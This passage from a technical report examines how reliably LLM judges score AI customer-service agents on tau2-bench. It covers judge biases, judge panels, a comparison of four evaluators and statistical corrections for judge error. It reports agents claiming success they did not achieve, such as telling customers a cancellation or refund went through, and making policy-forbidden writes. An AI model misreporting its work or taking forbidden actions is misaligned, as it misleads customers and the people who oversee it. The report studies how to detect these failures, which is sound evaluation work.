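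Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so it can differ between studies even when the judge is equally good. For example, a hypothetical judge accepts 83% of correct episodes and rejects 85% of incorrect ones. If agents succeed 30% of the time, 70% of the episodes it accepts are correct. If they succeed 53% of the time, 86% are. In *AgentRewardBench*, the agents' success rates as judged by experts were mostly well below 50%, while 52.8% of the episodes in the phone study were successful. The phone study also used newer language models.

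A phone screenshot often shows whether the agent did what the user asked, such as setting an alarm. An airline agent's confirmation of a cancellation looks the same whether or not the policy allowed it, so the judge needs the policy and the booking record to tell the difference. Information about the right answer therefore probably matters more for judging an airline agent than for judging many phone tasks.

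Agreement also depends on whether the question has a right answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, but only 0.49 on MT-Bench, where people said which of two chatbot answers they preferred. Its raw agreement on MT-Bench was 85%, excluding comparisons that people called a tie.

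The choice of human raters can matter more than the size of the judge. As judge size increased from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in Narayanan's tests, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

To isolate the effect of giving a judge information about the correct answer, researchers would have to keep the episodes, labels and judge the same and change only what the judge is told, as Im did with the airline policy. Until there are more such experiments, a company should not expect results obtained with grading notes to carry over to live traffic, which has no answer key to write the notes from.

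### Biases and repeatability

A judge has position bias if it favours the answer in a particular position, such as the first of two. To measure this, researchers show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often the first answer wins, which should be half the time if there is no bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, the first answer's win rate was less than 10 percentage points from 50% for 19 of the 21 judges. The worst judge, Qwen 3 8B, was 19 points off. A judge with no overall preference for either position can still give a different verdict on individual pairs when the order is swapped. For the median judge, swapping changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. A company can run every comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the two verdicts match.

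Length bias means favouring longer answers whatever their quality. Norman and colleagues found almost none, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did find an effect when they padded answers with innocuous text. On their measure, length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. The studies used different models, benchmarks and kinds of test, and a judge may ignore ordinary differences in length but still react to deliberate padding.

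Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output above equally good output from another model. The evidence on agents is mixed. In *AgentRewardBench*, the GPT-4o judge overestimated the GPT-4o agent's success on WebArena by 7.7 percentage points and the Qwen agent's by 19.3, the opposite of what self-preference would produce. But the lowest kappas in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, 0.60 and 0.71, came from the one agent that ran on the same model as the judge, GPT-4.1. Those samples are small, and the paper does not report whether the judge was too generous or too strict. A company that uses the same model for agent and judge can check for self-preference by comparing the judge's false passes on that agent with those on other agents.

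Position bias and most measurements of length bias involve choosing between two answers, so they are weak evidence about a judge that reads one episode and answers yes or no. The findings on repeatability apply more widely. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias but was among the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-worst position bias and a reliability of 0.988.

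Judges that score one answer at a time can also be consistent without agreeing closely with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges, which each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, although the raters agreed almost perfectly with one another. LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23 points too high on average.

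### Changing the judge model

Replacing a judge's language model can change an agent's measured success rate even if the agent stays the same. Companies eventually have to make this change, or choose to, because the provider retires the old model or a better or cheaper one appears. In the phone study by Wang and colleagues, changing only the model moved a judge's accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 percentage points, depending on the design. The researchers examined the hardest cases with two of the models and found that one mostly rejected successful episodes, while the other mostly accepted failed ones.

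Accuracy alone can hide such a change. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. Switching models rarely changed accuracy much, but it moved leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. For a judge that makes 35 errors in 1,000 verdicts, an increase of that size would replace about 20 wrong rejections with 20 false passes, leaving accuracy the same. An airline using that judge would review fewer episodes and miss more forbidden cancellations.

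More detailed instructions in the prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 points, so a company can tune a judge's prompt against human labels, as the digital bank Nubank has done. Reducing the model's reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

A newer or larger model is not always a better judge. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons across four datasets, each between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 or successive releases of MiniMax. Only two showed a statistically robust gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on one dataset but fell from 78% to 77% on another.

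Before switching judges, a company can run the old and new ones on the same labelled episodes and compare their false passes and false failures separately. It should also repeat the check periodically, even when it keeps the same judge, because providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues note.

### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, a company might ask several and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right 80% of the time and costs three times as much as one judge.

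Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and computed the correlation between the errors of every pair. It averaged 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

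effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With r at 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39).

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Giving more accurate judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but the pattern also held on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

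Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less, because repetition only evens out random variation. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the errors of repeated votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The panel in Kohli's main experiment was still right more often than the average judge, at 72% compared with 67.5%. A company without labels can't tell which judge is best, so it might reasonably prefer a panel to a judge picked at random.

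The other use is to find verdicts that people should check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that majority votes were wrong on 19 to 37% of items across five benchmarks. They scored each verdict's risk without using labels. The scores were based on how uncertain the judges were, how well each judge's answer fitted the others', and, where they had the data, how much answers changed when they reordered the candidates or altered the rubric. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the panel was wrong on 23% of all items but only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. A low score does not guarantee a correct verdict, since judges can share a mistake. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

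Nine judges that read the same transcript without the booking record may all pass the forbidden cancellation for the same reason. In both Kohli's and Yang's experiments, models from different companies still made correlated errors. Giving evaluators different evidence may work better, such as having one judge read the conversation while a program checks the database.

### The case for using judges anyway

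LLM judges cost much less than human reviewers. In April 2026, the models tested by Norman and colleagues had list prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If each episode and its policy total 20,000 tokens, a model can read 1,000 episodes once for $3 to $100, plus a little for writing the verdicts. A person paid $20 an hour who spends 20 minutes on each episode would cost about $6,700. Asking the most expensive model ten narrow questions about each episode, three times each, would cost $3,000, less than half as much as the person.

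The best judges also agree well with reference labels on questions that have a right answer, with kappa reaching 0.88 on JudgeBench and 0.90 on RewardBench. Im's two annotators reached only 0.31 on policy compliance, although that is a very different task. Cheap human labour is not necessarily a better alternative, since Narayanan's largest judge tracked the experts far more closely than the crowdworkers did.

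Consistency is valuable too, though it does not prove that a judge is right. A judge with a fixed model and prompt does not get tired or change its criteria halfway through a batch, as human annotators sometimes do. If its errors stay stable, a company can measure them on a labelled sample and correct the overall success rate. People often skip collecting the labels this requires. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgment.

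The strongest argument for using an LLM judge is that it can check every episode. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 episodes and 100 of them contain a forbidden write. A mediocre judge that accepts 98% of correct episodes and rejects 40% of incorrect ones would flag 238 episodes, including 40 with forbidden writes. People reading 238 random episodes would expect to find only two or three. Reading the flagged episodes would therefore uncover about 17 times as many forbidden writes, even though most of the flags are false alarms. The judge would still miss 60 forbidden writes, so people also have to read a random sample of the 9,762 episodes it passed.

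## Four evaluators compared on the same episodes

Because a live service has no answer key, companies often report an LLM judge's pass rate as the agent's success rate. This seems reasonable because the judge nearly always gives the same verdict when it reads an episode twice. It also reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls, whereas gold-state scoring mostly checks the final database.

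The last step does not follow, because an evaluator can be reliable without being valid. Im tested the argument by scoring the same episodes in four ways and comparing the verdicts with human labels.

### The four evaluators

Two agents, based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent tried every task three times in each of four settings, for a total of 2,160 episodes. Three of the settings added run-time checks.

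Gold-state scoring, the benchmark's own method, compared each result with a complete answer key. An LLM judge, also based on GPT-4.1 mini, read the simulated customer's instructions and the conversation, including tool calls, and returned pass or fail. It did not see the policy or the answer key. A second judge used the same model and prompt but also received the full policy.

The fourth evaluator, the expected-write check, uses no language model. It checks the answer key for whether the task calls for any write, and the tool log for whether one went through.

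| | A write went through | No write went through |
|---|---|---|
| A write was due | Pass | Fail (missed write) |
| No write was due | Fail (forbidden write) | Pass (correct refusal) |

For the cancelled reservation, the answer key contains no write but the log shows a successful cancellation, so the expected-write check reports a forbidden write. Gold-state scoring also fails the episode, but reports only that the result is wrong. The expected-write check does not examine what a write contains, so if a customer was entitled to cancel one reservation and the agent cancelled another, the episode would pass.

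### A repeatable judge that passed almost everything

The judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with gold-state scoring on only 56.2%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that gold-state scoring failed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that gold-state scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that gold-state scoring passed. Overall, the judge passed 95.6% of episodes, compared with 53.4% for gold-state scoring. A rule that passed every episode would have agreed with gold-state scoring 53.4% of the time, less than three percentage points below the judge, which read the conversations.

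The judge's high pass rate also explains much of its repeatability. Two unrelated sets of verdicts, each with a pass rate of about 95%, would match on roughly 90% of episodes by chance.

The expected-write check gives some idea of what the judge missed. In a little under half of the 929 episodes, the agent also failed this check, meaning it made a forbidden write or missed a required one. In the rest, the agent was right to write or hold back, but something else was wrong, such as the content of the write.

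The 56.2% agreement rate would be much higher with more capable agents, even if the judge stayed the same. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 τ²-bench episodes from newer models, and gold-state scoring passed 82% of them. If the judge accepted the same shares of successful and failed episodes as in Im's experiment, it would agree with gold-state scoring on about 83% of these episodes but still pass 92% of the failures.

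### Which evaluator agreed with people

To find out which evaluator is wrong when two disagree, Im used the human labels on 120 episodes, weighted to represent all 2,160. The table shows how often each evaluator's verdict matched the human answer to each of the three questions. The last row is a rule that always answers "yes".

| Evaluator | Task handled correctly | Policy followed | Decision to change data correct |
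|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-state scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Expected-write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On the task question, gold-state scoring matched the annotators' labels far more often than the judge did, and the judge barely beat a rule that labels every episode yes. Gold-state scoring still led the judge by 28 percentage points on the labels the annotators had agreed on independently, so the result did not depend on how they had settled their disagreements.

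No evaluator beat the "always compliant" baseline on the policy question, but this is only weak evidence that automatic policy checking cannot work. The annotators often disagreed about policy, which limits how well any evaluator could score. Each evaluator also gave only one verdict per episode, which the study compared with all three human answers. A judge that had to answer the policy question separately, or check one rule at a time, might do better. The two judges came close to the baseline mainly because they passed almost everything.

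### Forbidden writes and a stronger judge

The annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes among the 120 episodes. Both judges passed all 11, so adding the policy to the prompt made no difference.

The judges still passed forbidden writes when they read the full transcripts. The judge without the policy passed 10 of the 11, and the judge with it passed all 11. The full transcripts were a useful check because the main experiment, to save space, had cut each tool result to 600 characters and removed the middle of long transcripts. This affected 57 of the 120 episodes, and a missing detail such as a booking date could have caused a false pass.

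Im then tried two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and the much newer reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol, on the full transcripts. In the table below, sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J are for the task question and are derived from the study's published error shares. "Fully correct" means the annotators answered yes to all three questions.

| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
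|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 11% | 0.09 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 100% | 11% | 0.11 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 23% | 0.14 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 92% | 21% | 0.14 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 70% | 0.46 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 26% | 100% | 0.26 | 0 | 40 |
| Expected-write check | 97% | 50% | 0.47 | 0 | 2 |
| Gold-state scoring | 80% | 84% | 0.64 | 0 | 9 |

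Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was a far better judge than the older models, though it still passed more than half of the forbidden writes. Its J was about the same as the expected-write check's, but Sol caught more of the incorrect episodes and rejected more of the correct ones. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good.

With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught every forbidden write but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures. An airline using it would have to review most of its agent's good work. Adding the policy had almost no effect on the older models, so a company cannot assume that giving a judge the policy will make it more accurate.

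Sol may have been applying rules that the annotators did not count. Both τ²-bench policies allow the agent only one tool call at a time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of airline turns with tool calls and 20.6% of retail ones. Gold-state scoring does not check this rule, and the annotators judged compliance by the state at the end of the conversation. A judge that applied the policy literally would fail many episodes that they considered correct. This is a guess, because the study does not analyse the 40 rejections.

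### Limits of the comparison

The perfect scores of the expected-write check and gold-state scoring on the 11 forbidden writes are weak evidence of how well either method works. An episode counted as one of the 11 only if the annotators agreed that the decision was wrong and a write went through when the answer key contained none. The expected-write check tests for that second condition, so it was certain to catch all 11. Gold-state scoring was almost certain to catch them too, since an unexpected write usually leaves the database different from the answer key.

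The 11 cases are informative about the judges, but the sample is small. Even if the episodes were independent, passing 11 out of 11 would be compatible with a true pass rate as low as about 72%, and Sol's 6 out of 11 would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 23% to 83%.

A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which the annotators labeled the decision to change data as wrong. Gold-state scoring failed 40 of them, and the expected-write check failed 24. The GPT-4.1 mini judges failed between 6 and 9, depending on their input, while Sol failed 34 when it was not given the policy and 51 when it was. In 25 of the 29 episodes that the expected-write check missed, a write was due and did occur, but its content or timing was wrong.

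The check also requires knowing in advance whether a write is due. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That would work for requests that always or never require a write, but not for cancellations, because the airline's policy allows some and forbids others. The company would have to work out the right decision from the booking record before it could use the check on a live cancellation.

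The labels came from two annotators, the study's author and a colleague at the same company. They labelled blind, which reduces the risk of bias, but outside annotators might have read the policy differently.

The agents were also old by late 2026, and all the judges came from one company, OpenAI. Newer agents may make fewer forbidden writes, or make them in ways that are easier or harder to spot. Without run-time checks, the agents made forbidden writes in 58 of 300 airline episodes but only 2 of 240 retail episodes, partly because the retail tasks seldom call for a refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also points out that the retail cancellation tool returns an error unless the order is still pending and the reason is valid, while the airline tool does not check the policy's conditions.

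The study left out the telecom part of τ²-bench, where results could differ again. Barres and colleagues designed that part so that the customer also has tools and can see whether a fix has worked. *PolicyGuide* found no telecom writes with a missing look-up among the episodes that passed, although such writes were common in the other two parts.

### What gold-state scoring misses

Gold-state scoring came closest to the human labels, but it still made errors. In 7% of all episodes, it passed the agent when the annotators thought the agent had mishandled the task, and in 11% it failed the agent when they thought the agent had handled the task correctly.

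Some of the episodes wrongly marked as failures probably come from faulty answer keys like those found in the original airline tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that errors and ambiguities in those tasks understated the consistency of leading agents by nearly 50%. Consistency here means how often an agent solves the same task on all five attempts.

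Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 112 τ²-bench episodes and found 11 wrong verdicts, eight of them failures that should have been passes. In one, a customer was cancelling two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key required $1,628, which included the reservations being cancelled. The paper is somewhat careless, since it lists this airline case under retail, and it promotes its own benchmark as a better alternative, but the arithmetic in the example is easy to check.

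A database check can wrongly pass an agent because the database stays unchanged both when the agent properly refuses a request and when it does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) tested an agent that ended every conversation immediately. The agent passed 38% of the original τ-bench airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The expected-write check has the same weakness, because it passes any agent that does nothing when no write is due. A judge that read the conversation would easily detect that the agent never replied.

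The end state can also hide the order of an agent's actions. The retail policy forbids further changes to an order once its items have been modified. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes three episodes where an agent modified the items first and then updated the address. The tool allowed it, the database ended up the same as if the agent had updated the address first, and all three episodes received full marks.

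The near-misses that Rabinovich and colleagues counted are a more serious example. In these, an agent reached the correct end state without a required look-up. They occurred in 8 to 17% of episodes with a write, and the policy allowed the writes involved. Im describes them, not quite correctly, as policy violations in that share of write calls.

An agent with few visible violations can still rely on luck. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of explicit policy violations among the six models, at 12% of its episodes, but the highest near-miss rate, at 17.3% of its episodes with a write. The look-up that agents skipped most often was checking a flight's status before rebooking a customer onto it. The researchers added the flight-status tool to the benchmark themselves, but they also accepted other look-ups that supplied the same information.

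Counting near-misses is error-prone because a program has to recognise every look-up that could have supplied the missing fact. To test this, one of the researchers labelled about 400 episodes by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same near-misses as the researcher, in 7% of episodes. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex overlooked valid look-ups and reported near-misses in 17 to 20% of episodes. A company measuring near-misses should therefore first check its program against human labels.

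### Confident endings

Advani's study suggests why judges pass so many failed episodes. Of the 9,876 episodes, 1,730 failed gold-state scoring. In 616 of those failures, which Advani calls false successes, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by telling the customer a refund was on its way. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail but 3% in telecom.

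Five language models then judged a sample of 295 episodes under several prompts. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.640, with the agent's last message removed, but scored 0.576 with it included. Judges tended to rate an episode as more complete if the agent ended by asserting success, for example by politely confirming a cancellation, whether or not it had succeeded.

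Giving the judges the benchmark's own task specification, including the expected actions, did not help, and the best score with it was 0.632. This is surprising, because Chong and colleagues' judges did well with notes on what the agent should have done. However, Chong and colleagues asked about one required step at a time, whereas Advani's judges received the whole specification and were asked only whether the agent had completed the task. Information about the right answer may help only if the prompt makes the judge compare the episode with it.

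Advani assigned the label "false success" by searching the last messages of failed episodes for phrases such as "has been cancelled". The label therefore covers agents that truthfully report a forbidden cancellation as well as agents that claim one they never made. In the first case, a judge that only checked whether the agent had done what it claimed would correctly find nothing wrong. Faulty answer keys may also have added some episodes in which the agent succeeded. Both problems would lower the judges' scores.

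Advani proposes a simple classifier based on word frequencies instead. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, well above any judge. Advani also reports that flagging 10% of episodes caught 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge, but these figures are not comparable. The reported precision implies that about 7% of the classifier's test episodes were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught at most 22% of the false successes in its sample by flagging 10% of episodes. The classifier also needs labelled examples from the service it monitors. When it was trained on airline episodes and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67.

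### The question each evaluator answers

Gold-state scoring checks whether the agent produced the result in the answer key. If the key is right, it is the best of the four at detecting wrong results, but it doesn't show whether the agent checked the facts first. Replaying the policy rules against the trace, as Rabinovich and colleagues did, does show this.

The expected-write check tests only whether a write happened when one was due and did not happen otherwise. It identifies the error, which helps a company find the cause, and it costs almost nothing to run once someone has established which writes were due.

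The judges without the policy had to decide for themselves what counted as success. The older models mostly judged whether the conversation appeared to end well, which is useful for finding agents that give up or never reply, but not forbidden writes. GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly. With the policy, it came closer to judging whether the episode contained anything objectionable, and its "fail" verdicts were weak evidence that the agent had done the wrong thing.

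## Turning judge verdicts into a trustworthy success rate

The share of episodes a judge passes usually differs from the share the agent handled correctly, because the judge's false passes and false rejections rarely cancel out. If a company knows how often each error occurs, it can calculate the success rate from the pass rate.

### The correction formula

Suppose an agent handles a share θ of its episodes correctly. The judge passes those at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and passes the rest at a rate of 1 minus its specificity:

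pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so this simplifies to

pass rate = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to LLM judges.

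For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6. If it passes 60% of episodes, the success rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. Other success rates produce these pass rates:

| True success rate | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

The pass rate is too high for a weak agent and too low for a strong one. It is correct when the true success rate is 75%, but only because false passes and wrong rejections cancel out there.

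The table also shows that a real improvement of 10 points, from 50% to 60%, raises the pass rate by only 6 points. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the difference a judge reports is always the real difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.2, the same improvement would appear as 2 points, and a company might dismiss it as noise.

They therefore recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges the same way. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violated a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge was right more often overall (90% vs. 85%), but its J was lower (0.49 vs. 0.61), so any real difference between two models would look smaller in its verdicts.

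### How many labels it takes

A company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, so a corrected success rate has two sources of uncertainty. The pass rate comes from a limited number of judged episodes, and the judge's error rates come from a limited number of labelled ones. Lee and colleagues combine them in one formula:

variance = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

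Here P is the pass rate, n is the number of judged episodes, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of episodes labelled incorrect and correct. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate.

Suppose the judge in the example passes 60% of 10,000 episodes, and the company has labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect episodes. The interval for the true success rate runs from about 41% to 59%. Only 3% of the variance comes from the number of judged episodes, so judging a million more would hardly narrow the interval.

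In an example with the same error rates, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than 10 points. However, the pass rate in that example is 30%, which corresponds to a success rate of zero, and they cut off the part of the interval below zero. At a pass rate of 60%, the formula requires roughly 700 labels.

With 200 labels, the company could ignore the judge and report the share of a random sample that people marked correct. At a success rate of 50%, that interval would be 14 points wide, compared with 18 points for the corrected judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to beat labels alone, and at 85% it does so only when the agent succeeds about half the time. If both are 90%, the correction helps for success rates between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot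 Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition for beating labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Labeling 100 incorrect episodes may also be hard, because annotators don't know which episodes are incorrect until they read them. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, they would have to read about 1,000 random episodes to find 100 failures.

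### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from a random sample of episodes that people have labelled. The company compares the judge's pass rate on that sample with the share people accepted, then subtracts the difference from the judge's pass rate on all episodes.

For example, a judge passes 60% of 10,000 episodes. In a random sample of 200, people accept 104 (52%) and the judge passes 122 (61%). The judge's rate in the sample is 9 points too high, so PPI subtracts 9 points from 60% and estimates a success rate of 51%. The human labels alone would give 52%, but the judge passed slightly more of the sample than of the full set, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than average.

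A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge can shift the estimate. It starts from the 52% in the labels and adds a weight times the difference between the judge's two pass rates. A weight of 0 gives the labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. For the judge in the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives 51.4%. The best weight approaches 0 as a judge becomes less informative. With enough data, PPI++ is therefore never worse than using the labels alone (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*).

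Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labelled episodes are a random sample of those being evaluated. Applied to the running example, with a true success rate of 50%, 200 labels and 10,000 judged episodes, their formulas give these widths:

| Method | Width of the 95% interval |
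|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 18 points |
| Human labels alone | 14 points |
| PPI | 12 points |
| PPI++ | 11 points |

Without the judge, the company would need about 320 labels to match PPI++. If reading an episode takes 20 minutes, using the judge saves about 40 hours.

The saving depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests that PPI is worthwhile when the squared correlation between them is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The judge in the example scores 0.375, just below the 0.4 threshold. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate statistics, but 15 is far too few for a precise success rate.

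Merad and colleagues tested PPI++ on 568 conversations with AI assistants that experts had labelled as safe or risky. A judge rated 65.5% of them risky, while the experts rated 52.5% risky. With 100 expert labels at a time, prediction-powered methods produced intervals 16 to 20% narrower than those from the labels alone. But when *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used such methods to estimate workers' average ratings of AI output, the estimates typically varied as much as those from labels alone, and the intervals were wider for every number of labels tested.

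PPI can also fail if the labelled sample has a different success rate from the episodes being evaluated. Suppose a company labelled episodes last month, when its agent succeeded 75% of the time, and the rate has since fallen to 50%. The judge in the example would also have passed 75% of last month's episodes, so PPI would subtract nothing from this month's pass rate of 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the true rate of 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

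### When the judge is too weak to correct

Im's results show what happens when J is close to zero. By Im's weighted estimates, the agents handled 56.8% of all episodes correctly. The GPT-4.1 mini judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. Im does not report J, but these shares imply it:

- sensitivity = (56.8 − 1.8) / 56.8 ≈ 0.97
- specificity = (43.2 − 39.9) / 43.2 ≈ 0.08
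- J ≈ 0.04

This J is for the shortened transcripts of the main experiment; with full transcripts, it was 0.09. With a J of 0.04, the judge would pass about 92% of episodes if every one were wrong and 97% if every one were right, so each point of difference in the pass rate changes the corrected success rate by about 22 points. The judge passed 95.6% of the 2,160 episodes, which corrects to a success rate of about 72%, but the rate based on human labels was 57%. This error of about 15 points comes entirely from the 0.7-point difference between that pass rate and the 94.9% estimated from the labelled sample.

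PPI++ would give this judge's verdicts almost no weight because their squared correlation with the labels is only about 0.01. The company would still get a usable estimate, but it would come almost entirely from the labels.

Too few labels can also make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers estimated specificity from only three labelled titles that did not exist. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

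An impossible result can also come from putting the wrong quantity into the formula. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) entered the judges' accuracy where the formula requires a pass rate, and 30 of its 35 corrected values exceeded 100%. Used this way, the formula would always give a corrected value of exactly 100% for a judge that is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, so some values above 100% are unsurprising.

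### Comparing two agents with one set of labels

A company considering a new agent may already have labels for the old one. Reusing the judge's sensitivity and specificity estimated from those labels would save work, but it assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on both agents.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on university-style exam questions. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers and used those rates to correct both models' scores.

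In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates were very different:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, Mistral Large as judge | Gemma minus Qwen, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

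With shared labels, the correction made the comparison less accurate than using raw pass rates. Both 95% intervals were entirely below zero, so the wrong result looked statistically significant. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction treated Gemma's extra rejections as real mistakes and, because J was low, magnified them. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, but the true accuracy was 77%.

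Separate labels removed the false certainty, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The PPI++ estimate had the correct sign but overstated the size of the difference, even with twice as many labels.

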